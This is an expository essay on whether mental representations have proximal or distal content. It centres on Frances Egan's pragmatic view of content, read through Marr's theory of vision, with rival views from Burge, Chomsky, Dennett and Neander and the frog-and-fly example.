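# Proximal or Distal Content: Views on Which the Theorist Chooses

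## Proximal and distal content, and why causes alone do not choose between them

In philosophy and cognitive science, a mental representation is an internal state that stands for something, such as a cat, an edge, or the position of a hand. Theories of perception and movement use such states to explain how people and animals see what is around them and reach for it. Philosophers have argued intensively since the late 1970s over what makes a state stand for one thing and not another. Part of the difficulty is that a state inside the head is the last step in a chain of causes that starts in the world, and several of those causes seem to be things the state could represent. The same difficulty arises for language models, because researchers often name the models' internal states after things in the world, even though text is what activates them.

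### A cat, a retina and an internal state

Suppose someone looks at a cat on a wall. Light reflects off the cat into the person's eye and produces a cat-like pattern of stimulation on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Signals then travel along the optic nerve and cause a brain state, S. Suppose also that cats reliably cause S in this way.

In *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, Frances Egan distinguishes two things that the word "representation" covers. The vehicle is the physical state or structure, here some activity in nerve cells, and it does all the causing. The content is what S represents, which Egan spells out as the condition under which S represents accurately (its satisfaction condition). Papineau, in *Teleosemantics*, pictures this condition as a line dividing the ways the world could be into those that make the representation true and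 those that don't.

If S has the content that a cat is present, its content is distal, or far from S along the causal chain. If its content is that a cat-like pattern is present on the retina, its content is proximal, or close to S. The distinction is one of degree, since the light is more distal than the retinal pattern but more proximal than the cat. The chain also extends back past the cat to whatever brought it to the wall.

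A state misrepresents when it occurs but its satisfaction condition does not hold. In Egan's example, a large rat on a dark night produces a cat-like pattern on the retina, and S occurs. S misrepresents the rat as a cat if its content is *cat*, but it is accurate if its content is the retinal pattern. The physical events are the same whichever content S is given. S could also misrepresent the retinal pattern, if a drug or an electrode in the brain caused S without a cat-like pattern on the retina. The choice of content therefore determines which occurrences of S count as errors.

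### What "reliably causes" leaves open

On the simplest causal account, the content of a state is whatever reliably causes it. Jerry Fodor named this the crude causal theory, and Garson notes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?* that nobody accepts it. It still shows the problem most clearly, and the problem returns in more refined theories.

Cats reliably cause S, and so do the light they reflect, the retinal pattern and the activity in the optic nerve. Ranking these causes by reliability favors the retinal pattern over the cat, because a cat can cause S only by way of the pattern, while the pattern causes S even when a rat produced it. On Egan's reading, every link in the chain then falls into the extension of S, the set of things to which S correctly applies. A retinal pattern with no cat behind it would be enough to make S accurate, so the rat on the dark night would no longer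 cause a mistake.

Most parties to the debate regard this as the wrong result for ordinary seeing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) gives the example of someone who sees a chair across the room. She represents a solid object at a distance, not a pattern of firing in her retinas; otherwise she would not try to walk over and sit on it. Schulte (2018), in *Perceiving the World Outside*, treats it as a basic fact that perception represents external objects and not light waves or retinal images. The parties disagree about what makes perception represent external objects.

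### Disjunction and distality

The rat and the retinal pattern raise different problems, though a causal theory tends to face both. Roche and Sober state each problem clearly in *Disjunction and Distality*, using dogs and foxes instead of the cats and rats used here.

To see the disjunction problem, suppose that both cats and large rats on dark nights cause S. If a theory gives S the content *cat or large rat on a dark night*, then S is right every time it occurs. Roche and Sober allow that some states may have contents that are never false. But a theory that rules out misrepresentation altogether is wrong, because people often misrepresent things.

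The distality problem would remain even for a perceiver who never mistook a rat, or anything else, for a cat. Suppose that cats cause a certain type of retinal pattern, the pattern causes S, and nothing else causes S. A theory on which S represents the pattern is still wrong if S in fact represents cats, and a theory on which no belief is ever about anything beyond the senses is too extreme. The candidate contents are also related differently in the two problems. If a cat is present, it follows logically that a cat or a rat is present at the same moment. A cat and a retinal pattern are at different points in a causal process, and the presence of one does not follow logically from the presence of the other.

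Roche and Sober then ask whether any rule stated purely in terms of probabilities can solve both problems. Their chain runs from an earlier cause (whatever brought the cat to the wall) to the thing that ought to be the content (the cat), then to a proximal cause (the retinal pattern) and finally to the state (S). They assume that each cause raises the probability of what comes after it, and that each link "screens off" the ones before it. For example, once one knows whether the pattern is present, learning whether there is a cat does not change the probability of S.

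The most permissive rule assigns to S any content that raises the probability of S, and every link qualifies. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, show how far such permissiveness goes: activity in the light-sensitive cells of the eye also raises the probability that the day is sunny, that the person is awake and that the shops are open. A stricter rule assigns to S the one candidate that makes S most probable. This rule always passes over the cat in favour of the pattern, and the reason is simple arithmetic. Given screening off,

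Pr(S | cat) = Pr(pattern | cat) × Pr(S | pattern) + Pr(no pattern | cat) × Pr(S | no pattern).

The probability of S given a cat is thus an average of a high probability, for cases with the pattern, and a low one, for cases without it. If cats sometimes fail to produce the pattern, this average is lower than the high probability. In an example that Roche and Sober construct, S has a probability of about 0.99 given the proximal cause, 0.64 given the cause that ought to be the content, and 0.42 given the earliest cause. Artiga and Sebastián apply the point to the fusiform face area, a brain region that neuroscientists usually take to represent faces. On a rule of this kind, its activity would represent activity in another brain region, the thalamus, which also responds whenever a face is in view.

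Reversing the rule, so that S represents whatever is most probable given that S has occurred, helps with distality but not with disjunction. With the same set of probabilities, the right candidate is now the most probable, at about 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the earliest cause and 0.63 for the proximal one. Roche and Sober caution, though, that probabilities that favour the rule in this way may not occur in the actual world. The disjunction problem remains because, if rats as well as cats sometimes cause S, *cat or rat* is always more probable given S than *cat* alone, so the rule assigns S the content *cat or rat*.

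Roche and Sober examine eight basic rules and 240 combinations of them, and none solves both problems. They did find a further rule, built on the squares of probabilities, that solves both, but it fails once they require that cats and rats each raise the probability of S, as one would expect of causes. They present these results as a reason to keep looking, and the results apply only to theories that use nothing besides candidate causes and their probabilities. Other rules remain possible, such as stipulating that the content lies outside the body, but the light and all the causes that come before the cat are outside the body too. Egan worries more generally that if refinements make the relation that is supposed to determine content too elaborate, it explains nothing, because nobody can see why that relation in particular should determine content.

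### The naturalistic constraint

Most philosophers who have tried to add something to bare causation accept the naturalistic constraint, which requires that content be fixed by facts stated without words for meaning, purpose or interpretation. The constraint is meant to prevent circular explanations. Someone who explains why S is about cats by saying that the perceiver takes it to be about cats has assumed what needed explaining. Egan quotes Fodor's statement of the conviction behind the constraint: "If aboutness is real, it must be something else."

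An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* helps show what the constraint excludes. The height of a column of mercury in a glass tube depends on both the temperature and the pressure of the air, so the same tube can serve as a thermometer or a pressure gauge. People settle which it is by how they use it. No such user can settle what S represents, at least in a theory meant to explain where users and their purposes come from.

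Under this constraint, the failure to choose between cat and pattern is a substantive problem. Egan argues that determinate content and the possibility of error require each other. To call an occurrence of S an error is to claim that S occurred when its satisfaction condition did not hold. If a theory leaves open whether that condition concerns the cat or the pattern, it also leaves open whether S was mistaken on the dark night, and no further study of the rat, the eye or the brain will settle the question. Many philosophers regard a capacity for error as essential to representation. Smoke means fire in the sense that it reliably comes from fire, but smoke cannot be mistaken in the way a thought can. A theory that does not determine when thoughts are mistaken has not explained this difference.

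To find the missing fact, Fodor looked at how some causal connections depend on others, Fred Dretske at how a state came, through learning, to respond as it does, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander at the biological functions of the mechanisms that produce or use the state. Schulte added perceptual constancy, the capacity to respond in the same way to an object while the stimulation it causes varies widely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of causal theories, philosophers do not commonly agree that any approach has separated the right causes from the others without reintroducing semantic notions.

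### Four possible answers

One reaction is that some fact does decide between proximal and distal content, but nobody has yet stated it correctly. *Mental representation, naturalism, and teleosemantics* describes the aim as showing how the internal states of a wholly physical agent could represent the world "as a matter of objective fact". On this view, S would represent the cat even if no scientist had ever studied vision, and a scientist who said that S represented the retinal pattern would be wrong, whatever she was trying to explain. The view can allow exceptions. Garson reports that Dretske conceded that an organism with only one means of detecting something, such as a bacterium that steers by an inner magnet, has no clear capacity for misrepresentation.

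Egan holds that the choice among the cat, the light and the pattern depends on what the theorist wants to explain. Causes and correlations still limit the candidates, since nobody could justify reading S as a representation of share prices unless S followed the market. Theorists usually choose the cat because they want to explain how an organism succeeds in its surroundings. (The standard example, a frog that snaps at flies, involves a choice among several descriptions of the prey.) Appealing to explanatory interests plainly breaks the naturalistic constraint, so Egan keeps such contents out of the part of a theory that does the explaining. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, a summary of her 2025 book, she writes that mental states have "meaning and accuracy conditions only relative to a pragmatically motivated gloss", where a gloss is an informal account of what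 the theory describes in other terms. S therefore misrepresents the rat only relative to an assignment of the content *cat* that serves some explanation.

Robert Cummins makes content relative in another way. On his account, a state represents something only as part of a system that simulates a target, and it represents whatever it corresponds to in that target. If the target is the scene in front of the viewer, S may correspond to the cat, and if the target is the image on the retina, S may correspond to a region of that image. The question of which one S *really* represents is therefore incomplete unless it specifies a target. Egan holds that a purpose selects one content from several candidates, whereas for Cummins both assignments can hold at once, each for its own target. Once someone has named the target, whether the system simulates it is a matter of fact.

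Daniel Dennett holds that two assignments of content can make equally good sense of everything a creature does, and that in such cases no further fact makes one of them correct. W. V. Quine had argued much the same about rival translations of a language. Egan would say that a sufficiently specific explanatory interest breaks the tie, but Dennett claims that a tie can remain after considering all the evidence and every explanatory interest. Unlike enactivists such as Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who doubt that a naturalistic account of content is possible and propose to explain cognition without content, Dennett still attributes beliefs to people and animals, but he denies that there must always be a fact about exactly which beliefs they have.

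## Egan's reading of Marr: the computation and the gloss

Egan bases her view of content on how she thinks scientists assign contents in practice, and her main example is the theory of early vision in the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr wanted to explain how the visual system gets from flat images on the retinas to the shapes and positions of things in the scene. On his theory, it builds three descriptions in turn. The primal sketch records significant changes of brightness in the image, the 2.5-D sketch records the distance and slant of the visible surfaces, and the 3-D model describes whole shapes in a form suited to recognizing objects. Philosophers disagree about what, if anything, these structures represent on Marr's theory. The disagreement begins with the first operation, a filter that the retina applies to the image.

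### From light intensities to zero-crossings

The filter's input is a grid of numbers, I(x, y), giving the light intensity at each point of the retinal image. Intensity usually changes sharply where one surface ends and another begins, so finding sharp changes in the grid is a first step toward finding the surfaces.

The filter first smooths the grid. It replaces the intensity at each point with a weighted average of the intensities around that point, and the weights follow a Gaussian, the bell-shaped curve familiar from statistics. The weight at distance r from the point is

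G(r) = (1 / 2πσ²) · exp(−r² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the width of the bell. Smoothing suppresses variation on a scale finer than σ, much of which is noise.

The filter then applies the Laplacian, written ∇², which adds the second derivatives of the intensity in the horizontal and vertical directions. The first derivative measures how steeply the intensity rises or falls, and the second measures how quickly that steepness changes. As one moves from a dark region to a light one, the steepness grows until the middle of the change and then shrinks, so the second derivative goes from positive to negative. The point where it passes through zero is a zero-crossing.

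Smoothing and then taking the Laplacian gives the same result as applying one combined filter:

∇²G(r) = −(1 / πσ⁴) · (1 − r² / 2σ²) · exp(−r² / 2σ²).

This function is negative at the centre, zero at r = √2·σ and positive beyond that, so the filter in effect compares the light at a point with the light in a ring around it. Where the light is uniform, the two cancel out. Egan usually describes the output as the rate at which intensity changes, though strictly it is a second derivative. Marr held that the X channels leading out of the retina carry this output, and that the Y channels carry its rate of change over time.

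A row of eight intensities is enough to show the procedure. The weights (1, 2, 1)/4 replace the Gaussian, so each smoothed value is a quarter of the left neighbour, plus half of the original value, plus a quarter of the right neighbour. The two end values stay fixed. The smoothed value at the fourth position is (10 + 20 + 50)/4 = 20. Second differences replace the Laplacian. Each is the sum of a smoothed value's two neighbours minus twice the value itself, so the second difference at the third position is 10 + 20 − 20 = 10.

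| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Smoothed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Second difference | | 0 | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 | 0 | |

The sign changes between the fourth and fifth positions, where the original intensities jump from 10 to 50. Adding 30 to every intensity would not change the second differences, and doubling every intensity would double the second differences without moving the sign change. The location of the zero-crossing therefore depends on the pattern of the light, not its overall strength.

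Many different scenes could have produced this row, because the light that reaches the eye from a surface depends on both how much light falls on it and what fraction it reflects. Suppose 100 units of light fall on a pale wall that reflects half, giving the four 50s. The four 10s could come from a dark cat in front of the wall whose fur reflects a tenth of the same light, from a shadowed part of the wall where only 20 units fall, or from a stripe of dark paint that reflects a tenth. In all three cases the retina receives the same eight numbers, so the filter computes the same output. The sign change falls at the edge of an object in the first case, a shadow in the second and a stripe in the third.

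In Marr's theory, the visual system applies filters of several widths and gives special weight to sharp changes that show up at more than one width, because such a coincidence is unlikely unless something in the scene causes it. But a crisp shadow or a stripe of paint can produce the same coincidence as the outline of a cat. The filters cannot tell these cases apart, though later processes, such as comparing the images in the two eyes, can help.

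### Mathematical content and the theory proper

Egan (2014), in *How to think about mental content*, distinguishes two kinds of content that a theorist can assign to the filter's states. The mathematical content consists of the arguments and values of the function the filter computes. The input states represent the numbers in the grid, and the output states represent the values of ∇²G applied to that grid. The cognitive content, such as *light intensity*, *edge* or *change in depth*, belongs to the task the theorist wants to explain, which here is seeing.

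Mathematical content requires very little of the physical system. In Egan's simplest case, a device adds if its physical states map onto numbers so that, for example, going into the states for 2 and 3 causes it to go into the state for 5. She divides this mapping into two parts. A realization function groups physical states by the differences that matter to the process, which yields the vehicles. An interpretation function then assigns numbers to the vehicles. For Marr's filter, the realization function would group patterns of activity in retinal cells, and the interpretation function would pair them with intensities and second derivatives. On Egan's view, to describe a mechanism as computing a mathematical function just is to treat its inputs as representing the function's arguments and its outputs as representing the function's values.

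Egan gives the mathematical description priority partly because it is environment-neutral. The filter would compute ∇²G on a planet where light behaved differently, in a brain kept alive in a vat, or inside an auditory system, where the input would come from sound. She thinks it quite possible that each of the senses contains a mechanism of this kind. The description also puts the mechanism in a class that mathematicians and engineers already understand well. Her other main example, Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise's theory of how people reach for things, shows the same advantage. In their theory, the brain computes the positions of the hand and the target, then subtracts the first from the second to find the movement it needs. A sailor who knows where his ship and a buried treasure lie in relation to his home port can find his course by the same subtraction.

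The two kinds of content also bring two kinds of error. If a damaged filter produces the wrong value for its input, its output misrepresents the value of the function. Now suppose that the filter works perfectly at dusk and its output leads to the structure Marr calls an EDGE, to which the theorist has assigned the content *object boundary*. If a shadow produced the EDGE, the system has misrepresented a shadow as a boundary, even though it calculated correctly. Egan therefore says that this second kind of misrepresentation is relative to a task, because a calculation that usually helps the organism see what is around it has failed to do so on this occasion.

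Her other reason for separating cognitive content from what she calls the theory proper is that an explanation of successful vision does not need it. The theory proper includes the function that the mechanism computes, the algorithm, the structures on which the algorithm operates, and an account of how nerve cells carry all this out. It also includes what she calls the ecological component, which consists of general facts about the organism's normal environment. In Marr's case, one such fact is that sharp changes of intensity that coincide at several scales usually correspond to object boundaries or to changes in lighting or reflectance. On this explanation, the visual system computes ∇²G at several scales, the coinciding changes in its output usually correspond to something physical in the scene, and later processes use them to work out where the surfaces are. An organism with such a system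 will therefore tend to see what is where, to use Marr's phrase. The explanation does not need the premise that a state represents a boundary, because it relies on the correlation between the state and boundaries instead.

In the ecological component, the theorist can describe how regularly an EDGE occurs with discontinuities in the image, with object boundaries and with shadows, without having to choose between proximal and distal content. On Egan's account, the choice does not affect what the theory predicts.

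The argument from environment-neutrality is less secure than the argument from sufficiency, because critics can accept that the same calculation could occur in vision and in hearing without accepting that the states involved are of the same psychological kind. Egan (1992), in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, discusses an example from the philosopher Martin Davies. In the example, a component of the visual system, the visex, computes features of surfaces from the differences between the images in the two eyes. A physically identical component of some creature's auditory system, the audex, computes properties of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature would notice anything. Egan concludes that the two components are computationally the same. Davies had used the example to argue for the opposite view, that a psychological theory should take into account where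 a component sits and what it responds to.

Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan's Deflating Mental Representation*, a review of Egan's recent book, makes a related objection. Even if the auditory system computes the Laplacian of a Gaussian, its states may not be of the same kind as those in the visual system. An aneroid barometer, for example, can serve as an altimeter or as a tire gauge, depending on what it measures and where. Orlandi thinks that Egan begs the question by assuming that the states are of the same kind. They disagree about whether a science of vision should classify states by the calculation they take part in or by the job they do in the whole organism. Egan's best argument for the first option is that it supports predictions about any environment, including environments where the organism would see nothing correctly. This is an advantage, but it does not show that vision science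 has no use for the second option.

### The jobs of the gloss

If the theory proper is enough to explain success, why do vision scientists talk about representing edges at all? Egan answers that such talk belongs to an intentional gloss, which she thinks serves several purposes even though it adds nothing to the explanation itself.

The most important purpose of the gloss is to link the theory with what it was supposed to explain. People ask how they manage to see where the furniture is, and that question already describes them as representing the world and usually getting it right. The theory proper answers in terms of functions such as ∇²G, algorithms and correlations, and a reader might not recognize this as an answer. Saying that the system represents edges connects this answer to the question, because representing edges is an obvious part of seeing furniture. The gloss also lets the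 theorist distinguish accurate runs of the mechanism from mistaken ones, even though the theory proper describes both in the same way. Egan (2014), in *Reply to Matthen*, accordingly allows that cognitive contents play a role in explanation, but she denies that they help determine which mechanism the theory describes.

A gloss also helps people keep track of what is happening inside the system. A long series of transformations of arrays is easier to follow if we can say that one array stands for light intensities, the next for discontinuities in the image, and a later one for changes in depth. The example also shows that a gloss can assign proximal contents to some structures and distal contents to others within a single explanation, though it doesn't settle which content best suits which purpose.

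Finally, a content can hold a place for a part of the theory that does not exist yet. A vision scientist may decide that there must be some structure that represents edges before she has any idea which cells realize it or what function they compute. She may call it an EDGE, as Marr does, in anticipation of its role. Researchers also describe a capacity as "shape from shading", which guides their search before they have a theory of how the capacity works. Egan admits that "gloss" is not quite the right word here, because there is little or no theory to gloss. She counts placeholders as part of the same practice because they too guide the theorist and will not appear in the completed theory. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, reply that researchers depend so heavily on such contents to identify vehicles that the contents belong in the theory.

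### Burge, Chomsky and Marr's text

Tyler Burge, a philosopher of mind, draws the opposite lesson from Marr's theory. He argues in a 1986 paper that the theory itself classifies perceptual states partly by what they are related to in the perceiver's environment, so distal contents belong to the theory. If Burge is right, a physical duplicate of a human being could have different perceptual states in an environment where different things normally caused the same retinal patterns. The rival view, individualism, holds that physically identical people must also be psychologically identical.

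Much in Marr's book supports Burge. According to *Marr's Theory of Vision and the Argument from Success* (1988), Marr aimed to show how the visual system determines the presence and position of objects from the retinal image. He also relied on what he called natural constraints, general truths about the physical world that the visual system exploits. One is that matter is cohesive, so the difference between the two eyes' images of a scene varies smoothly almost everywhere. Without such constraints, the retinal image would be compatible with far too many scenes. His terms "edge" and "surface" are distal too, and Egan herself says that he often describes visual processes in terms of the environmental features that go along with them. Francescotti reports that defenders of views like Burge's frequently cite Marr's theory as a respectable, successful theory of the kind they have in mind.

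Egan replied in 1992 that natural constraints explain why a mechanism works without determining which mechanism it is. The clearest case is Shimon Ullman's theory of how people see shape from movement, on which Marr drew. Ullman proved that three distinct views of four points in a rigid body are enough to determine the body's three-dimensional structure, so long as the points do not all lie in one plane. A visual system that treats moving things as rigid will therefore usually recover their shapes in a world like ours. The mechanism contains the assumption of rigidity only in the sense that it succeeds if the assumption is true. If the things around it were not rigid, it would go through the same steps and get their shapes wrong.

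She also cites passages from Marr that favour her reading. After giving the formula ∇²G for the retina's output, Marr calls it "a precise specification of what the retina does" from a computational point of view. He acknowledges that the retina does much else, such as converting light into nerve signals, and that what counts as a reasonable description of it depends on one's point of view. Elsewhere he warns against taking the edges and bars of the primal sketch to stand for things in the scene. Individually, they do not reliably coincide with object boundaries, so they lack "physical reality". The processes that group them respond only to their position, length, width and orientation.

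These passages are good evidence about the first stages of vision but much weaker evidence about the later ones. The formula describes only the retina. Marr's warning about edges and bars also seems to imply that other structures do correspond to things in the scene, and Egan agrees that Marr was looking for such structures. Burge's reading is most natural for the 2.5-D sketch, which is hard even to describe without mentioning the depth and orientation of surfaces. Egan can reply that such descriptions are convenient ways of picking out structures that a complete theory would specify mathematically. But her argument then depends on a claim about what a complete theory would look like, which the text does not settle.

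Philosophers who think that Marr's theory attributes content disagree about whether that content is distal. *Content, Computation and Externalism* lists Burge, Patricia Kitcher, Davies and Lawrence Shapiro among those who hold that it is broad, meaning that it depends on the environment, and Gabriel Segal and Peter Morton among those who hold that it is narrow, meaning that physical duplicates share it. Segal argued for narrow content because the edges of the primal sketch correlate reliably with features of the image but not with features of the scene. Egan argued in 1992 that this did not motivate assigning narrow content, because a regular connection with the image was not enough to justify claiming that a structure represents the image.

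The linguist Noam Chomsky holds that the theory attributes no such contents at all. Marr writes that he is studying vision as "a mapping from one representation to another", and Chomsky argues that "representation" here does not mean a representation *of* something. A person might be in the same internal state after seeing a real rotating cube, a series of brief flashes or some other stimulus to the retina, or after imagining a cube. When we call the state a cube-representation, we say what type of state it is and which role it plays in processing, just as we can sort pictures into unicorn-pictures and horse-pictures although there are no unicorns. On Chomsky's reading, talk of edges and of errors is part of an informal presentation that motivates the theory, and it reflects human interests that have no place in science. The formula for the retina and the grouping of uninterpreted edges and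 bars fit this reading as well as they fit Egan's.

Egan agrees with Chomsky that the theory is distinct from its informal presentation and that distal contents belong to the presentation. But she thinks the theory does attribute mathematical contents, since anyone who says that the retina computes a function already treats its states as standing for numbers. She also thinks Chomsky underrates the informal presentation. Vision science sets out to explain a capacity that people can exercise well or badly, and a theorist who drops all talk of getting things right can no longer show that the theory explains this capacity. Finally, she objects that Chomsky's notion of representation is too thin, because it would count every intermediate state of an intelligent system as a representation.

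Egan calls Chomsky's position Ersatz Representationalism. She calls the opposite position, which she attributes to Jerry Fodor, Hyper Representationalism. It holds that mental representations have their contents essentially, that they can misrepresent, and that some naturalistic relation determines their contents. Of these claims, Egan accepts only that representations can misrepresent, and only relative to a task. Her position therefore shares something with each of the others, and so does Marr's text. *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena* plausibly suggests that the text permits such different readings because Marr never systematically explained what he meant by the computational level of a theory. He gave theories of particular visual tasks and left philosophers to work out the general idea.

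### From the papers of the 1990s to *Deflating Mental Representation*

Egan began with the question of whether psychological theories are individualistic. *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?* (Egan 1991) examined Fodor's argument that science always classifies things by their causal powers, so that physically identical people must have the same psychological states. Egan replied with an example of two identical answering machines. One is for single people and answers callers with "I love you", and the other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and answers with "Isle of View". The machines produce the same sounds, but linguists would classify their messages as different because of where the machines are. So classifying things by context is not in itself unscientific. Egan concluded that psychology need not be individualistic, but that its goals make it likely to be.

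The 1992 paper added that a computational theory can be individualistic even if the contents people assign to its states depend on the environment, because the theory does not classify the states by their contents. On this view, contents are like the models physicists use to make a formal theory intelligible. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, represented Michael Faraday's lines of force as liquid flowing through tubes, though nobody thought that magnets contained liquid. Egan's later view is already present here in outline. By 2010, in *Computational models*, she was describing representational content as a gloss on the computational characterization of a process.

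Some details of Egan's account changed between 1992 and 2014. In 1992 she treated facts about the normal environment as a supplement to a computational theory, needed to explain an organism's success. By 2014 she had moved them into the theory proper. The change matters because her claim that the theory proper suffices to explain success would be false without those facts. In 1992 she also described the inputs and outputs of a computation in purely formal terms and did not speak of mathematical content, which became central in 2014. And by 2014 she allowed that a theorist may have good reason to say that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image, though in 1992 she had seen no motivation for assigning a proximal content of this kind. She had come to count keeping track of the process among the purposes that can justify assigning a content.

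Egan's book *Deflating mental representation* (2025) grew out of her 2021 Jean Nicod lectures in Paris, one of which was on theories and glosses in cognitive science. In her summary of the book, she makes three claims. The first is that treating a mental state as a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about. The search for a missing fact that would connect a brain state with cats rather than retinal patterns assumes the opposite. The second is that mental states do not have their contents essentially, so the same kind of state might have had a different content or none. If an organism used the EDGE structure for hearing, the structure would not represent an edge in that organism. In an environment where the structure did not help with any task, theorists might have no reason to assign it a cognitive content. The third claim is that attributing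 content always has a pragmatic motivation, since content serves to describe, for certain purposes, features of the mind that do not themselves involve meaning.

The book's later chapters apply these claims beyond vision science, to the everyday practice of explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and to the nature of perceptual experience. Egan does not conclude that representations are a fiction, because a theorist can be right or wrong about which vehicles a system contains and about the algorithm that operates on them.

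It is less clear how mathematical content fits with the second claim. In 2014 Egan wrote that computational states have, at most, their mathematical contents essentially. The two statements are compatible if we distinguish the neural state from the computational type the theorist assigns it to. A state that does not stand for a value of ∇²G is not a state of a ∇²G computation, though the same neural activity could have been described differently. According to Orlandi, the book compares assigning numbers to the brain with measurement. When an object has a mass of seven grams, the number captures something real about how the object compares with others, but the object has no special relation to the number seven. So Egan sees little point in asking whether the structures in the motor system *really* represent vectors.

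Orlandi replies that if this is all mathematical content amounts to, it is doubtful that it deserves to be called content. A realist will also ask why a mathematical description captures the causal organization of the visual system so well, and may answer that the system really does compute with states that have content. Oron Shagrir, by contrast, argues in *On Egan's Conception of Computation* that causal organization may not even settle which function a system computes. In his example, the same physical gate computes OR under one interpretation of its states and AND under another, and which interpretation explains an organism's movements depends on the situation. If cases like this are common, explanatory purposes may already play a part in the mathematical description, before the theorist takes any state to represent an edge or a cat.

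## How the purpose of an explanation selects a content

A theorist who has worked out what the visual system computes still has to decide what to say its states represent. Egan lists the considerations that guide this choice as features of cognitive content, but it helps to treat them as a procedure, because each one rules out some candidates that the others allow.

### From a capacity to a content

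The theorist starts from the capacity she wants to explain, which determines the domain from which she can draw contents. A theorist of vision wants to know how people see what is in front of them, so Egan expects her to look for properties that can structure the light, such as the depth and slant of surfaces. A theorist of reaching looks instead for the positions of nearby objects and the angles of joints. A theorist of vision would not assign the smell of a cat as a content, even if some state in the visual system varied with it.

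Facts about tracking then limit the candidate contents within the domain. A state can track something by varying reliably with it. A set of states can also track a set of things by matching its structure, as the points on a map match places. In Egan's example, a system's states could track share prices, barring a miracle, only if they were causally connected to the prices. So the theorist can't assign whatever content she likes. But tracking usually leaves several candidates, since a state that tracks cats also tracks retinal patterns, and any set of states matches many sets of things in structure.

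The system must also use the state in a way that supports the capacity. Suppose a state in a trader's brain makes his pulse quicken whenever the market falls. The state may track share prices well. But if nothing in his brain uses it when he decides what to buy or sell, we have no reason to count it as a representation of prices when we explain how he trades. In Marr's theory, later processes do use an EDGE to work out where the surfaces are.

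On Egan's view, the theorist chooses among any remaining candidates by salience and ease of explanation. The content should be something that her readers can recognize and that makes the explanation easy to follow, even if this requires some idealization. On these grounds she will usually choose the cat over the retinal pattern. The brain state S tracks both, however the brain uses it. But the theorist normally wants to explain how people succeed in dealing with their surroundings, and a person who reaches out to stroke a cat succeeds by touching the cat. If the theorist says that S represents the cat, she can connect S with this success directly, whereas if she chooses the retinal pattern, she has to add that such patterns usually come from cats.

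The same considerations can favour a proximal content. Zero-crossings, the points where the output of Marr's filter changes sign, occur early in visual processing. A zero-crossing may result from a change in depth, surface orientation, illumination or reflectance, and these have little in common apart from their effect on the image. Egan says that if a structure's causes are "too disjunctive", the theorist may decide to assign it a proximal content, for example that zero-crossings represent discontinuities in the image. This choice helps the theorist and her readers keep track of what the system is doing at that stage.

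Egan does not say how varied the causes have to be before a theorist should prefer a proximal content. An EDGE can result from the same four kinds of change as a zero-crossing, and she allows that it represents them, so the variety of causes is not enough to explain why she treats the two differently. Presumably it also matters that later processes use EDGEs to find surfaces, while the processes that operate on zero-crossings need only their positions in the image.

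Terence Horgan and George Graham propose that conscious experience can select the content instead. On their view, conscious states have determinate contents by their nature, and only one assignment of contents to a person's other states would fit these and make the whole rationally coherent. Egan sees no reason to think that experience provides enough fixed points to do this without help from explanatory considerations. She also points out that scientists do not assign contents this way. C. R. Gallistel, for example, studied how the Tunisian desert ant finds its way, including where it succeeds and fails, and concluded that it has an internal representation of its current position. He made no assumptions about what the ant experiences. This is good evidence about scientific practice, but Horgan and Graham make their claim only about humans and could accept that scientists assign contents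 without consulting experience.

### Flies, food and small dark moving things

The standard test case comes from research on the frog's visual system that Jerome Lettvin and three colleagues published in 1959. A frog snaps its tongue at any small dark thing that moves through its visual field. Where frogs normally live, these things are usually flies, which are good food for frogs. The state that triggers the snap therefore correlates with flies, with food and with small dark moving things. All three descriptions are distal, so the choice is among ways of describing what is in front of the frog, not between the fly and the frog's retina. Philosophers who derive content from biological function have defended each of the three.

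Egan matches each description to a different explanatory project. If the theorist wants to explain the frog's role in its ecological niche, she is likely to choose *fly*, because the explanation concerns how one species depends on another. If she wants to explain how the process contributes to the frog's survival, *food* is the natural choice. If she wants to explain how the visual mechanism works, she might prefer *small dark moving thing*, because the mechanism responds to anything like that. Each choice also changes which snaps count as mistakes, as two imaginary cases show.

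| What the theorist explains | Content she assigns | The frog snaps at a lead pellet | The frog snaps at a poisonous fly |
|---|---|---|---|
| The frog's role in its niche | *fly* | Error | Accurate |
| The frog's survival | *food* | Error | Error |
| How the visual mechanism works | *small dark moving thing* | Accurate | Accurate |

Egan calls it "something of a fool's errand" to look for the single correct candidate. In *Content is pragmatic*, Egan (2020) applies the same reasoning to toads, whose prey-catching mechanism is better understood. Drawing on detailed neuroscientific work, Karen Neander argued that when a toad snaps at prey, its internal state has the content *moving worm-like stimulus at location x*. That state is activity in certain cells of the optic tectum, in the midbrain. The cells respond to worm-like things that are neither flies nor food, and they do not respond to flies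 or food that do not look like a moving worm. Egan agrees that Neander's description fits the cells better than *fly* or *toad food*, but she takes it to be a convenient way of stating what the cells respond to, whereas Neander takes it to be what they represent. Further experiments on the cells would not resolve this disagreement, because both already accept the same account of when the cells fire.

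The theorist's purpose does not settle every question about the frog. Quine's work on translation suggests other candidate contents, such as *fly stage*, a brief slice of a fly's existence, and *undetached fly part*. Whenever there is a fly in front of the frog, both of these are there too, and a frog that detected either would be just as well fed. Neither the ecologist nor the physiologist has an interest that favours one of the three contents over the others. Egan answers that theorists write in a public language, and public languages treat flies, not fly stages, as the ordinary objects. Theorists therefore assign the content *fly* because of a convention they inherit and probably never consider. Egan still counts this as a pragmatic matter, because the naturalistic constraint excludes appeals to public meaning just as it excludes appeals to explanatory interests.

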